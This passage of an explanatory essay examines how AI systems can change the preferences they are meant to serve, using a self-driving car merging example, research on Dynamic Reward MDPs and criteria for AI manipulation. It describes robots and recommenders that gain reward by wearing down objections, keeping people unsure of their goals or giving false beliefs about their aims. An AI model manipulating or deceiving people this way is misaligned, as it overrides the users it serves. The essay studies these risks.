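Adding the person's reward to the robot's objective works only if that reward doesn't change. Suppose each merge adds 1 to a car's reward and subtracts 2 from the reward of the driver it cuts off, and the car weights both equally. A single merge scores −1, so the car waits. Now suppose that after five mornings of being cut off, the driver is resigned to it and no longer minds. Over 20 mornings, merging every day scores 5 × (−1) + 15 × 1 = 10. A car that plans that far ahead will merge every day because it expects the repeated merging to make the driver stop minding. By the driver's original preferences, the total is −20.

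Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe such problems as *Dynamic Reward MDPs*. An ordinary MDP has one reward function. A Dynamic Reward MDP has a family of them, R_θ, and its transition rule,

T(next s, next θ | s, θ, a),

says how an action changes the person's θ as well as the state. Here θ covers anything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and moods. Sagheb and colleagues' framework also predicts how people change, but prediction doesn't settle which version of the person should judge the outcome.

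In the example, the car scored each merge by what the driver wanted at the time. If it used only the driver's final preferences, the first five mornings would no longer count as losses and the total would rise to 20. Using only the initial preferences gives −20, so the car waits. Waiting seems right here, but the same rule would also bind the car permanently to the first-day wishes of someone who was nervous of robot cars and would soon have got used to them.

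An assistant that serves a person's initial preferences can even influence them in ways they come to hate. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike being one. An assistant that served his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there.

The mathematics also does not show which changes are legitimate. In another of the paper's examples, a recommender system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He rates this influence at −100 beforehand and any more of it at +100 each time afterwards. The same numbers could describe a teacher who makes a reluctant pupil read novels until the pupil loves them.

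Shortening the planning horizon helps only sometimes. The car that looked one merge ahead left the driver alone, and Carroll and colleagues prove for a simple class of problems that, if influence leads to a higher average reward, a long enough horizon will make it optimal. But a short horizon can miss harm that influence does later, such as when a website gains a click with a misleading headline and loses the reader's trust. A long horizon stops a car from using up a driver's patience, but also gives it time to change what the driver wants.

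Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either encourages influence people might object to or is too cautious to be much use. Their most careful proposal allows a policy only if every version of the person would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. The driver who minds being cut off would veto every merge in the example. Almost any merge would fail this test, because the test counts only the influenced person's reward and ignores the car's passenger. It is also unclear what "doing nothing" means for a car already on the road.

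### Is it manipulation to keep people guessing?

Some robots keep their influence by being hard to predict, and participants in the BAIT study trusted the car less when it was unpredictable. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, discuss four criteria for judging whether such behaviour is manipulative: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They don't combine these into a single definition.

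A system has an *incentive* to influence someone if doing so increases its reward. The One-Step drone clearly had one, because its objective included a bonus for the person's uncertainty about its reward function. *Intent* means roughly that the system's behaviour comes from planning how to affect its objective. This doesn't require a mind. The drone's pursuit of the uncertainty bonus also fits this definition. The unified car of Sagheb and colleagues planned to slow drivers down, but its unpredictability may have been partly a by-product of its random search.

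*Covertness* is the degree to which people don't know how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues say that people who know about the influence have been persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't. By this test, an assertive merge is closer to coercion than to manipulation, because the other driver can see the car coming in and braking is the only acceptable option.

Keeping people unsure of a robot's goal is harder to classify, because they can still tell that the robot is affecting them. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which is about language models, lists obscuring one's intentions among the ways manipulation bypasses a person's judgement, and this description fits the drone well.

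A useful test may be whether the influence would still work if the manufacturer explained it. A car could give way in a random 70% of encounters, and drivers who were told this would still not know what it would do next. The drone's method depends on people being unsure of its goal, so telling them the goal would remove much of the uncertainty that its objective rewards. It is therefore much more reasonable to call the drone's unpredictability manipulation than the car's. The term fits Losey and Sadigh's plate-carrying robot better still, because that robot gave people a false belief about its aims.

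Whether influence is harmful depends on what it is compared with. Drivers lost progress beside the unified car, which counted against them under the rules of their game, but the same loss might have been justified if they had been speeding past a school. Carroll and colleagues note that people disagree about whether manipulation has to be harmful, since changing someone's mind without their knowledge may wrong them even when it leaves them better off.

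They also reject the simplest rule, that all intentional influence is manipulative. A program that chooses the order of maths exercises is supposed to change what students believe, and students can ask for that.

### Why some influence is worth having

Always giving way doesn't stop a self-driving car from affecting other drivers. Sagheb and colleagues point out that people may start to drive aggressively around it.

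Merging also shows the drawback of refusing to influence anyone. Suppose a car is waiting at the end of a slip road, and the gaps in traffic vary at random around an average of 2 seconds. If the car needs a 6-second gap to join without slowing anyone, it will wait about 32 seconds on average while a queue builds up behind it. If drivers are willing to ease off a little, so that it needs only a 3-second gap, the average wait falls to about 4 seconds. Each driver who eases off loses a moment, but everyone in the queue gains. The car's objective still needs to include some form of courtesy, because otherwise nothing in it would favour passing up a 3-second gap when there is a 6-second gap right behind it.
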